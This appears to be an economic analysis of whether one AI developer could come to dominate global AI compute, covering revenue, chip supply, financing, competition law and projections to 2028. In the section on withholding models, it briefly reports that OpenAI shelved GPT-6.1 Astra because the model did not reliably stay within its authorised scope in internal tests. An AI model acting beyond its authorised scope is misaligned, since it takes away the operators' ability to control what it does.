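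Anthropic's accounts suggest that price cuts have slowed its revenue growth only slightly so far. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, growth would have been at most $6 billion, and probably less, since lower prices also attract customers. But Anthropic was short of compute, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to cut prices much. The effect of falling prices should be larger once supply catches up with demand.

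### How much of the value the developer keeps

Patel doubts that AI work will pay human wages mainly because customers keep most of the value. If an AI worker does a job worth $100,000 a year, its developer has to collect at least $41,000 of that, or 41%, to keep the loop going at today's compute price, and 78% at $25 million per megawatt. Employers won't switch from people to AI without some saving, so a developer that needs 78% of the old wage has little room to lower its price.

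Customers who gain a lot also buy more, and Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). The finance newsletter OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, doubts that most of them are earning or saving enough to justify the expense. If that is right, many will cut back. They can do so easily because about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from usage-based sales.

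How much revenue the developer can collect depends on competition. Khaleej Times cites data from Ramp, an expense-management company, showing that about 13% of its customers' AI spending went to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 8% to Anthropic's Claude Fable. It also cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI costs were exceeding their budgets. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to replace some of its use of Claude with its own models. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue.

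A modest loss of pricing power would stop the loop. If competition reduced revenue per megawatt of inference capacity from $50 million to $40 million, the growth factor would fall from 1.23 to 0.98.

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026, despite strong competition. Its adjusted operating margin, which also subtracts research and most other costs, then fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, but Nolan attributes this largely to the expensive short-term compute. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic, told Reuters that he expects the "vast amount of value" to go to whoever has the best models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because its models were less impressive than OpenAI's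 for a time, and he expected sales to pick up again after Opus 5.5. On that reading, the developer with the best model keeps its margin while the others lose theirs, and the lead can change within a few months.

### More money for the same chips

Even a developer with high margins can buy only the chips that exist. If every developer's revenue doubles in a year when the supply of compute is fixed, the price of compute doubles and nobody gets more of it. The growth factors in the table above assume a constant compute price, which is reasonable when one small developer grows but not when all developers grow at once.

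When supply is fixed and all buyers pay the same price, a developer's share of compute equals its share of total spending on it. If a developer spends $60 billion and everyone else spends $540 billion, the developer gets 10%. If automated labour raises its spending to $200 billion and everyone else's rises to $800 billion, its share doubles to 20%. The price of compute also rises by two-thirds, so the developer spends more than three times as much for twice the compute. If everyone else's spending had risen to $1.8 trillion instead, the developer's share would have stayed at 10%.

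To raise its share of compute, a developer therefore needs to earn more from automated labour than its rivals do. Widespread automation alone would not be enough, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and the cloud companies that sell open-weight models would all collect some of the revenue. Many companies that earn more with the help of AI could also rent chips of their own.

Supply grows in the longer run, but slowly, for the reasons given earlier. Anthropic, for example, had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but still told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. It seems to have been limited by the chips it had reserved a year or more earlier, and the extra money mainly allowed it to pay SpaceX's prices.

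### Research or revenue

A developer that wanted to grow as fast as possible by reinvesting its revenue in hardware would use nearly all of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic used at most 27% for this in the first half of 2026. Patel estimates that a typical developer uses about 50% of its compute for research and 10% for building the models it will release. He says that the main training stage for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had a few gigawatts in total.

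Dwarkesh asked how a developer would explain to shareholders that it was moving compute from sales to research. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, a developer with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would give up $200 billion of annual revenue by moving 10% of them. Patel thought that Anthropic and OpenAI would do it anyway, because in his view the only reason to have so much inference capacity is to pay for a larger training fleet.

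Shifting compute from sales to research can pay for itself. If the developer goes from selling work on 40% of its compute to selling on 30%, its revenue stays the same as long as each megawatt still used for sales earns a third more. Patel expects a much larger increase by the end of 2027, from $30–40 million per megawatt of inference capacity to $70–80 million, although not all of the increase will come from the additional research. The immediate loss may also be smaller than $200 billion, because the last 2 gigawatts would probably earn less than the average.

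A developer also needs much of its research to keep the revenue it already has. OnlyCFO notes that models released in the six months to September accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A developer that stopped research to sell more would do well for a few quarters, until rivals released better models. To illustrate, the newsletter counts half of Anthropic's research spending as a cost of sales, which would reduce its first-half gross margin to about 55%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but some such adjustment gives a better idea of what Anthropic earns from each sale.

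Research becomes more attractive when AI workers do it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve the next AI systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic warned in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. AI workers doing this research earn no revenue, but they can raise effective compute. If they find a way to do the same work with half the calculations, 5 gigawatts become as useful as 10, and the developer doesn't have to bid for scarce chips. Rivals may copy the method or find it themselves, so the advantage might last only months.

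The developer still has to pay the rent on its research chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half was about 6.8 times what it spent on serving customers. At a compute price of $13 million per megawatt, that is roughly $89 million of revenue per megawatt of inference capacity. If Anthropic can spend 73% of that on compute, the revenue from each megawatt serving customers covers the rent on about 5 megawatts in all, so it could use as little as 20% of its compute for sales without outside money. If the compute price rose to $25 million, the minimum would be nearly 40%, and Anthropic would have to move chips from research back to serving customers or spend investors' money. It raised $107.3 billion from investors in November, enough to pay for compute at its third-quarter rate of spending for more than two and a half years.

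## What stops one buyer from taking everything

A developer that earns more per megawatt than anyone else can outbid the rest of the market. But in late 2026, two developers earn a lot per megawatt, and each raises the price of compute for the other.

### Two strong bidders

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was $50 billion a month later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), but that figure is uncertain because Axios had reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in September. Patel expected each company to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. If their capacities are equal, Anthropic earns about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI per megawatt of total capacity. The true ratio may be lower, because Anthropic's revenue includes money it passes on to the cloud companies that resell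 Claude, or higher, because Anthropic probably has less compute than OpenAI.

In the allocation formula used earlier, an advantage of 1.6 gives Anthropic 62% of the compute it and OpenAI divide between them if *e* is 1, 72% if *e* is 0.5, and 56% if *e* is 2. Patel told Dwarkesh that the two companies would take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, so with *e* at 1, Anthropic would get 25% to 31% of that year's new supply. To take 80% of the pair's compute at the same *e*, it would need to earn four times as much per megawatt as OpenAI.

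So far neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has kept a lead for long. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its annualized revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 47% over the same period, though annualized and quarterly revenue are not quite the same measure. OpenAI's figure then stayed flat for two months, while Anthropic added $10 billion in October.

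A developer could pull away from a rival only if its lead outlasted the rival's contracts. Developers reserve most of their compute a year or more ahead, so a few good quarters affect the next round of contracts, not the current fleets. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. As long as it can pay, those chips will go to OpenAI even in a year when its models are second best.

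A developer could gain share faster if a rival ran out of money. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, while $750 billion of payments spread evenly over four years would be $188 billion a year. The actual payments probably start lower and rise later, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it isn't close to failing. If it did stop paying, Oracle and its other suppliers would have to find new tenants for several gigawatts at once. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, and its share could jump by more than it could gain in years of ordinary bidding. But Google, Microsoft and Meta would also want the chips and have the money to bid for them.

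### Owners who can wait

Some of the largest owners use their chips themselves. At the end of 2025, Google was running about 2.3 million H100e for DeepMind and its own products, Meta had about 1.8 million running and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. Together these made up 30% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide, and Chinese companies had another 5%. If none of these companies had been willing to rent out what they were using at a price an outside developer could afford, that developer could have controlled at most 65% of the world's running compute.

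Google, Meta and SpaceX can also hold new capacity back until the price rises, which most cloud companies cannot do. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $45 million for a megawatt of computing equipment at 7.5% interest, about the rate that CoreWeave expects on its next loan secured by Nvidia chips. Repaying the loan over five years costs about $11 million a year. If a developer signs in advance at $13 million a year, the company can make the payments. Without a signed customer, it might get $30 million a year if chips are scarce, or $8 million if there is a glut, which is too little to repay the loan.

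On average, the company would earn more by waiting if it thought the chance of a shortage was above 23%. But its lender gets none of the extra money in a good year and takes a loss in a bad one, so it insists on a signed customer before the company builds, when the customer can still choose among many builders. The developer also expects a lower price because it has to pay its $13 million even in a glut. Once the chips are running, the owner is in a much better position, because a developer that is turning customers away can earn money from those chips within weeks and would otherwise have to wait a year or more for someone else to build.

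Patel said that Meta was "effectively hoarding compute", and that only Meta and SpaceX, which can decide later whether to use their compute for their own projects or rent it to a tenant, were plausible candidates for third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, which cites the Financial Times. Even if all of that went on computing equipment, it would pay for about 6 gigawatts, an eighth of what Patel expects the world to add that year.

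The evidence that owners will refuse to sell is mixed. SpaceX rented out much of Colossus once the price was high enough, and Google sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators. Amazon mostly rents out its chips, but it spreads them among competing customers. Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had signed new cloud agreements with it since the summer, and added GPT-6 Astra to the models it sells. Meta is the best example of an owner that keeps its chips, and it may need them. It told investors that its consumer AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run, though it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

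A leading developer can get around these owners by signing early with companies that need a customer in order to build. Anthropic's contracts with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda are probably of this kind, but they make up less than a fifth of the cloud commitments Kahn counted. The rest are with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, which can afford to build without a customer. A leading developer can also own its hardware, as Anthropic has begun to do with TPUs and OpenAI with its own chip. Otherwise it has to pay more than the chips are worth to their owner, which for a company like Google includes the value of not helping a competitor. Patel doubted that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell enough for the two developers to reach 70–80% of new compute in 2028. But an owner can hold chips back only while it can afford them, and that has recently become harder.

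### When the money runs short

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in minus its capital spending. For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centres from their own earnings and had plenty left over. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four biggest spenders ran out:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Share price after the results |
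|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | down almost 7% in late trading |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | down 12.6%, its largest one-day fall ever |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | down 7% |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | down 0.2% |

王 (2026) reports the cash flows in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* and points out that Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and money tied up in TPUs waiting for sale. In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together generated $36.4 billion of free cash flow. Amazon's free cash flow was also negative over the twelve months to September, at −$42.4 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that all four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over those twelve months, down from $209 billion the year before.

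Falling share prices do not themselves reduce a company's cash, and Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and the companies have already used their easiest source of extra money, which was cutting share buybacks. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle cut buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of the year, to $13.6 billion, according to *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026), so they can't save much more that way. Some of the older businesses that fund the spending are also slowing. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and that Amazon's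 online stores grew by just 2%.

So the companies have turned to borrowing and selling shares. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that AI companies issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, including $279 billion from the hyperscalers, which was more than two and a half times what they had issued in all of 2025. Maureen O'Connor, who runs Wells Fargo's sales of highly rated corporate bonds, said investors begin to resist when a single issue exceeds about $25 billion. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall* reports that advisers suggest at most two issues a year. That would limit each company to roughly $50 billion a year. If the $279 billion covers the usual five hyperscalers, they averaged $56 billion each, so they may already have reached the limit.

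Investors now demand much more interest from some borrowers than from others. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond. In the three months to December, the typical spread rose by 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 1.18 for data-centre projects and 1.78 for Oracle. On four of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds it rose by 5.57 points, which pushed their yield to around 17.5%. At that rate, the $45 million loan in the earlier example would cost about $14 million a year to repay, more than the $13 million in rent. CoreWeave plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027 and rely on loans secured by its chips. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely* quotes a bond manager as saying that investors were treating Oracle and SpaceX like companies with much worse credit ratings.

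Equity has been easier to raise. In June, Alphabet announced a sale of about $85 billion in shares, its first in more than two decades. In the autumn, Meta announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion. According to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*, $60 billion of that would come from sales spread over time at market prices, so Meta may raise less.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its price range, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to six suppliers and investors raised another $26 billion. At $83 Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion discussed in October. In the following weeks the price fell below $83 and then rose to about 45% above it.

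OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June and hoped to complete it in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027. It has also struggled to raise money from private investors. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not closed the deal (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which could make its borrowing more expensive.

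A dominant share would require a very large amount of money. Ten gigawatts is a fifth of the capacity Patel expects the world to add in 2027, and the computing equipment for it would cost about $450 billion, nearly as much as all the debt AI companies issued in 2026. If a developer rents, someone else has to raise the money, and lenders look closely at who the tenant is. Black Pearl Compute leases a data centre to Amazon, and its spread rose by only 0.61 points, about half as much as the typical data-centre project's.

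Chip suppliers provide some of the missing money. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom took part in Anthropic's private sale and expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion, and O'Connor expects more such arrangements in 2027. But chip suppliers also fund a developer's rivals. They probably prefer to keep several large customers in business, because a chipmaker with only one would have little power over prices.

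A shortage of finance may do more to slow the growth of the world's compute than to prevent concentration. Neoclouds and heavily indebted companies such as Oracle have to cut back first, which leaves a developer with a lot of cash facing fewer competitors. S&P, the credit-rating agency, expects the free cash flow of six large data-centre owners, including SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If Anthropic can still raise money in those years and OpenAI can't, the shortage will help Anthropic pull ahead.

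### The cost of holding back a model

A developer can outbid others only if its models earn more than theirs, and withholding its best model loses it some of that advantage. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a developer that withholds its newest model for that long is selling one little better than the open-weight models anyone with enough chips can run. Its revenue per megawatt of inference capacity would fall towards the $10–15 million that a megawatt costs, though gradually, because business customers don't all switch at once.

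When Patel warned of this in August, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra and had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic was holding back a model that outsiders believed was the successor to Mythos. Patel said the best model in the world dated from February.

Events since then only partly support him. In September OpenAI began releasing Astra, reserving its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and sales surged. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 to a mixed reception, and its revenue stopped growing. At the end of November its annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, a gap of about $12 billion a year, which would rent about 0.9 gigawatts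 at $13 million per megawatt.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from shelving it. People familiar with the company blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 may also have taken some of OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter while it withheld or restricted its most capable models, which counts against a strong version of Patel's claim. It seems a developer can hold back its best model without much loss if its second-best is still better than what its competitors sell.

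Pausing training costs less at first. If OpenAI had 4 gigawatts in August and used 60% of them for research and training, two weeks' rent on that share came to about $1.2 billion. The direct cost was probably well below that, because the pause covered only part of the training and OpenAI could move some of the chips to other work. The larger cost comes later if the next model is late and customers leave in the meantime.

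A developer can reduce these losses by selling a restricted version of a model, as OpenAI did with Astra, or a smaller model from the same family. GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale through Amazon by the end of October. The developer can also use a withheld model for its own research. Patel thought that if AI began to speed up AI research, a developer might deliberately keep its best model six months ahead of what it sells. This works only if the model is safe enough to use inside the company. Patel said that in August OpenAI had not deployed Astra widely even among its own staff.

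Rules that apply to every leading developer would leave their relative positions unchanged but help everyone else. Patel argued that the restrictions were slowing the American developers much more than the Chinese companies that release open-weight models. If so, cloud companies that run those models could afford to pay more for chips relative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two leaders' combined share would grow more slowly.

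### Whether outbidding rivals is legal

Competition law usually deals with sellers that charge too much, but it also covers powerful buyers. The classic concern is monopsony, a market in which one dominant buyer can buy less than it otherwise would, so that the price falls and its suppliers earn less. A developer trying to take all the chips would instead buy more and push the price up. The legal question is whether it may do that to keep the chips from its rivals.

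The US Supreme Court considered this kind of bidding in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a case about logs. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its part of the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a smaller sawmill that went out of business, claimed that Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to drive it out, and a jury awarded it $26 million, which the trial court tripled. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the judgment. It held that a plaintiff claiming predatory bidding must prove two things:

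1. The higher bids raised the bidder's costs so much that it sold its own products at a loss.
2. The bidder had a dangerous probability of recovering those losses later through its power as a buyer.

The Court reasoned that companies bid more for many legitimate reasons, such as being more efficient or expecting demand to grow, and that a looser test would discourage them from competing.

Anthropic's purchases would almost certainly pass the first part of the test. It earned $1.71 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, even after paying SpaceX's high prices. If a megawatt of inference capacity earns $50 million a year, a developer could pay almost that much for it and, ignoring other costs, still not sell at a loss. OpenAI is a harder case because it loses so much money overall. But much of the loss comes from research, and courts usually compare prices with the cost of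 producing more of the product, which would exclude most research. A developer that rented chips and left them idle to keep them from others would be in more danger, since those chips would earn nothing.

The second part would be difficult to prove too. After driving out its rivals, the developer would have to force down the price of compute by buying less, but Nvidia and the cloud companies could then sell to Google, Meta or thousands of smaller customers instead. However, the Court noted that if a bidder's rivals for supplies are also its rivals for customers, the bidder might recover its losses by charging customers more. That wasn't the situation in the logging case, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for both compute and customers, so a plaintiff would probably rely on this point.

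A buyer can also hold back its rivals without taking losses. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain by making its competitors' supplies more expensive, even if its own costs also rise. In the earlier calculations of growth from reinvested revenue, when a megawatt costs $20 million a year, a developer earning $75 million per megawatt of inference capacity can still expand its fleet by 20% a year, while one earning $50 million has to shrink by 20%. By bidding the price up from $13 million to $20 million, the stronger developer would slow its own growth but stop its rival's. Under *Weyerhaeuser* this is probably legal as long as the stronger developer makes money on what it sells.

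Agreements that keep suppliers from serving competitors are riskier. A 1912 court decree cancelled contracts in which power companies had promised Alcoa not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers. A developer that asked cloud companies to promise not to rent to its rivals would invite a similar case. European law is less lenient towards dominant companies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that regulators do not have to prove that a company could recover its losses from predatory pricing. But the rule applies only to dominant companies. European courts presume that a company is dominant when its market share is above 50%, and no developer has half of the market for compute.

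Regulators have mostly worried about the cloud companies' influence over developers. The UK's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and at Microsoft's with OpenAI in 2025, and concluded each time that the deal did not qualify for a full merger investigation. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for the partners to switch suppliers, but did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The partnerships have grown since then. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more in the private sale.

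A leading developer that only signs more contracts and uses the chips faces little risk from competition law, at least in the United States. It would face much closer scrutiny if it tried to buy a major rival or demanded exclusive access to a supplier's data centres.

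## Projections of the leading developer's share to 2028

Romeo Dean, Josh You and Dylan Patel have each published figures for how far the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute could rise. They wrote more than a year apart and measured different things, so their numbers need converting before anyone can compare them.

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the two or three largest developers would each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% when he wrote. He expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so the leader's own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. For illustration, he made OpenAI the leader, rising from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%. He gave Google's frontier work 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's frontier work 6%. Dean thought revenue would pay for this growth, and that the leader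 would be earning $50 billion a year by the end of 2026.

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI offered what he called a "naïve illustration" using OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes that together they have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's triples. Their combined share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

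In August 2026, Patel put the same two companies' share of new compute at about 30% for 2026 and 40–50% for 2027. He also gave a conditional figure of 70–80% for 2028, while discussing what it would take for the pair to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of that year. He called that "a very aggressive goal" and wasn't sure that owners would sell them so much compute.

| | Dean | Epoch AI | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
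| Whose share | Each of the two or three largest developers | OpenAI and Anthropic together | OpenAI and Anthropic together |
| Share of what | All compute | All compute | Compute added that year |
| Growth of the world's compute | 2.25-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 30, 50 and 70 GW added in 2026, 2027 and 2028 |
| Forecast | 15–20% each by the end of 2027 | 20% to 40% in 2.5 years, about 80% in five | 30%, then 40–50%, then possibly 70–80% |

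### From a share of new chips to a share of all chips

Call a developer's share of the world's compute *s*, and let the world's stock grow by a factor of *g* over the year. If the stock starts at 1, it ends at *g*, and *g* − 1 of it is new. A developer that gets a fraction *f* of the new compute ends the year with a share of

(*s* + *f*(*g* − 1)) / *g*.

The formula ignores retired chips, which matter little in a market this young. It also treats a takeover of existing chips, such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, as if the chips were new.

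OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the compute running at the end of 2025. Using the middle of Patel's ranges, and assuming growth factors of 3, 2.5 and 2.2:

- 2026: (18% + 30% × 2) / 3 = 26%
- 2027: (26% + 45% × 1.5) / 2.5 = 37%
- 2028: (37% + 75% × 1.2) / 2.2 = 58%

The middle of Patel's ranges gives the two companies just under 60% of the world's compute at the end of 2028, and the top gives them about 62%. An even split of the middle figure would give each roughly 30%. If one of them instead won 62% of the pair's new compute from 2027 on, it would end 2028 with 35% of the world's compute and its rival with 23%. The allocation formula gave that 62% split for a 1.6-fold advantage in revenue per megawatt when *e* was 1. To have half of the world's compute by the end of 2028, a developer starting from 19% at the end of 2027 would need about 76% of all the chips added in 2028,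 which is as much as Patel thinks the two companies might take together.

### Which assumption matters most

The result for 2028 is an average of the pair's share of each year's chips, weighted by how much of the final stock dates from that year:

| When the compute was installed | Part of the stock at the end of 2028 | The pair's share of it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 6% | 18% | 1 point |
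| 2026 | 12% | 30% | 4 points |
| 2027 | 27% | 45% | 12 points |
| 2028 | 55% | 75% | 41 points |

About 70% of the total comes from the pair's share of 2028's chips, the number Patel was least sure of. Changing the assumptions one at a time has these effects:

| Change | Pair's share at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Start from 24%, as with a two-quarter deployment lag | 58% |
| The world's compute doubles every year | 55% |
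| The world's compute triples every year | 63% |
| The pair takes 30% of new compute in 2027 | 54% |
| The pair takes 50% of new compute in 2028 | 44% |
| The pair takes 30% of new compute in 2028 | 33% |

The starting share hardly matters, so uncertainty about who had how much compute at the end of 2025 barely affects the 2028 projection. Growth in world compute matters a little, because faster growth gives more weight to the latest chips, and the pair gets the largest share of those.

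The growth factors are uncertain too. The totals estimated earlier imply factors of about 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2, and using 2.6 for 2026 barely changes the result. Spending forecasts suggest a lower factor for 2027. Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers' capex to reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, and its projection for the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of what they spent. If spending rises by only 30% in 2027 and each dollar buys 30% more compute, the world would add about 56 million H100e that year and the stock would grow 2.1-fold. The pair's share at the end of 2027 would then be 36% instead of 37%.

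The choice of unit makes a larger difference. The compute forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031*, which draws heavily on Dean's, puts the world's AI compute at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 GW between them. If they took 30%, 45% and 75% of the 30, 50 and 70 GW in Patel's figures for 2026, 2027 and 2028, they would have 87 GW of the world's 180 GW by the end of 2028, or 49%. Measured in H100e, their share would be 58%, because a gigawatt installed in 2028 provides far more computation than one installed in 2025, and most of their hardware would be new. Patel's claim that they would control most of the world's usable computation relies on this effect.

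His 100 GW figure is also hard to reach by his own estimates. The pair would have about 35 GW at the end of 2027, so they would need to add 65 GW in 2028, or 93% of the 70 GW he expects the world to add. If the world added 80 GW, his upper bound, they would still need about 80% of that.

### When the headroom runs out

A developer can outgrow the world only by taking a larger share of new chips than it has of old ones. Its own compute grows over a year by the factor

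1 + *f*(*g* − 1) / *s*.

When *f* equals *s*, this is simply *g*, and the developer grows exactly as fast as world supply.

In Epoch AI's illustration, growing 4-fold in a world that grows 3-fold means taking a fraction of the new chips equal to one and a half times the current share:

| Year | Pair's share at the start | Share of new chips it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
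| 3 | 36% | 53% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% |

The path becomes impossible in the sixth year and implausible well before that. At the end of 2025, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese companies were using about 35% of the world's running compute. If they keep taking 35% of new chips for their own use, the pair can get at most 65% of new chips, and its growth has to slow once its share of the world's compute passes 43%, which happens during the third year on this path.

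Room to grow runs out sooner if more developers are growing this quickly. The five largest had 38% of running compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would need every new chip in 2028.

Patel's figures imply a similar slowdown. In the worked run, the pair's compute grows 4.3-fold in 2026, 3.6-fold in 2027 and 3.4-fold in 2028. Patel forecasts 90–100 GW of new compute in 2029, which would roughly double the world's stock. If the pair still took 75% of new compute that year, their own compute would grow only 2.3-fold, and their share of the world's stock would rise from 58% to 66%. Because they would already be getting most new chips, spending more would mostly raise the price they paid.

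Beyond that point, the leading developer's compute can grow 4-fold a year only if the whole industry's does. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, industry capex would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would be over $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world economy's current annual output. Josh You of Epoch AI thought such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

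He still expected progress to continue. If capex stays flat after 2027, when the world adds about 77 million H100e and the total stock reaches 130 million, better chips alone would raise additions to about 100 million in 2028 and 130 million in 2029. The stock would then grow 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029.

### The forecasts against late 2026

Dean's forecast for the leader has held up well. He predicted that the leading developer would use 14% of the world's compute between April 2026 and March 2027, and OpenAI will probably have 13% to 16% at the end of 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November also matches what he expected for the leader. To end 2027 with 15% to 20% of the world's compute, OpenAI would need roughly 15% to 24% of the compute added that year. It seems to have taken 14% to 19% of the compute added in 2026.

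His projections for the companies behind the leader have been less accurate. Anthropic may already have the share he gave it for the end of 2027, and it earns more than OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the former xAI, has about 4% of running compute and is not clearly on course for 12%, because SpaceX rents so much of its capacity to other developers. But SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to add 10 GW in 2027 and assumes in its revenue forecast that half of it goes to SpaceX's own AI teams. Those 5 GW would be a tenth of the world's new capacity and would lift SpaceXAI to about 8%. The 10 GW looks optimistic, since SpaceX's planned spending on Colossus in 2027 would pay for only about 6 GW.

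Epoch AI's illustration is roughly on course, though both of its growth rates were too high. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have 8.5 to 11.7 million H100e at the end of 2026, 2.9 to 4 times what they had a year earlier. The world's running compute grows about 2.6-fold over the same period. The pair's growth multiple would therefore be 1.1 to 1.5 times the world's, compared with 1.33 in the illustration.

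The same estimates give the pair 21% to 34% of the compute that came into service during 2026, so Patel's 30% is plausible but in the upper half of the range. Most of the uncertainty is about Anthropic. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, but its prospectus does not give its capacity in gigawatts. Patel puts that capacity above 5 GW by December. The OpenAI memo that Epoch AI used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 capacity predicted only 3 to 4 GW, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

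### What the companies have planned for 2027

If the pair took 45% of the new capacity in 2027, as Patel projected, they would have about 35 GW at the end of that year, or 17 GW each. He based his projection on contracts the companies had already signed, but the plans they have described are smaller. Josh You reported in May that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts, which he took to mean perhaps 12. The memo put Anthropic at 7 to 8 GW. Together that is about 20 GW, which the pair would reach by taking a fifth of the year's new capacity. Their share of the world's compute would then fall slightly in 2027.

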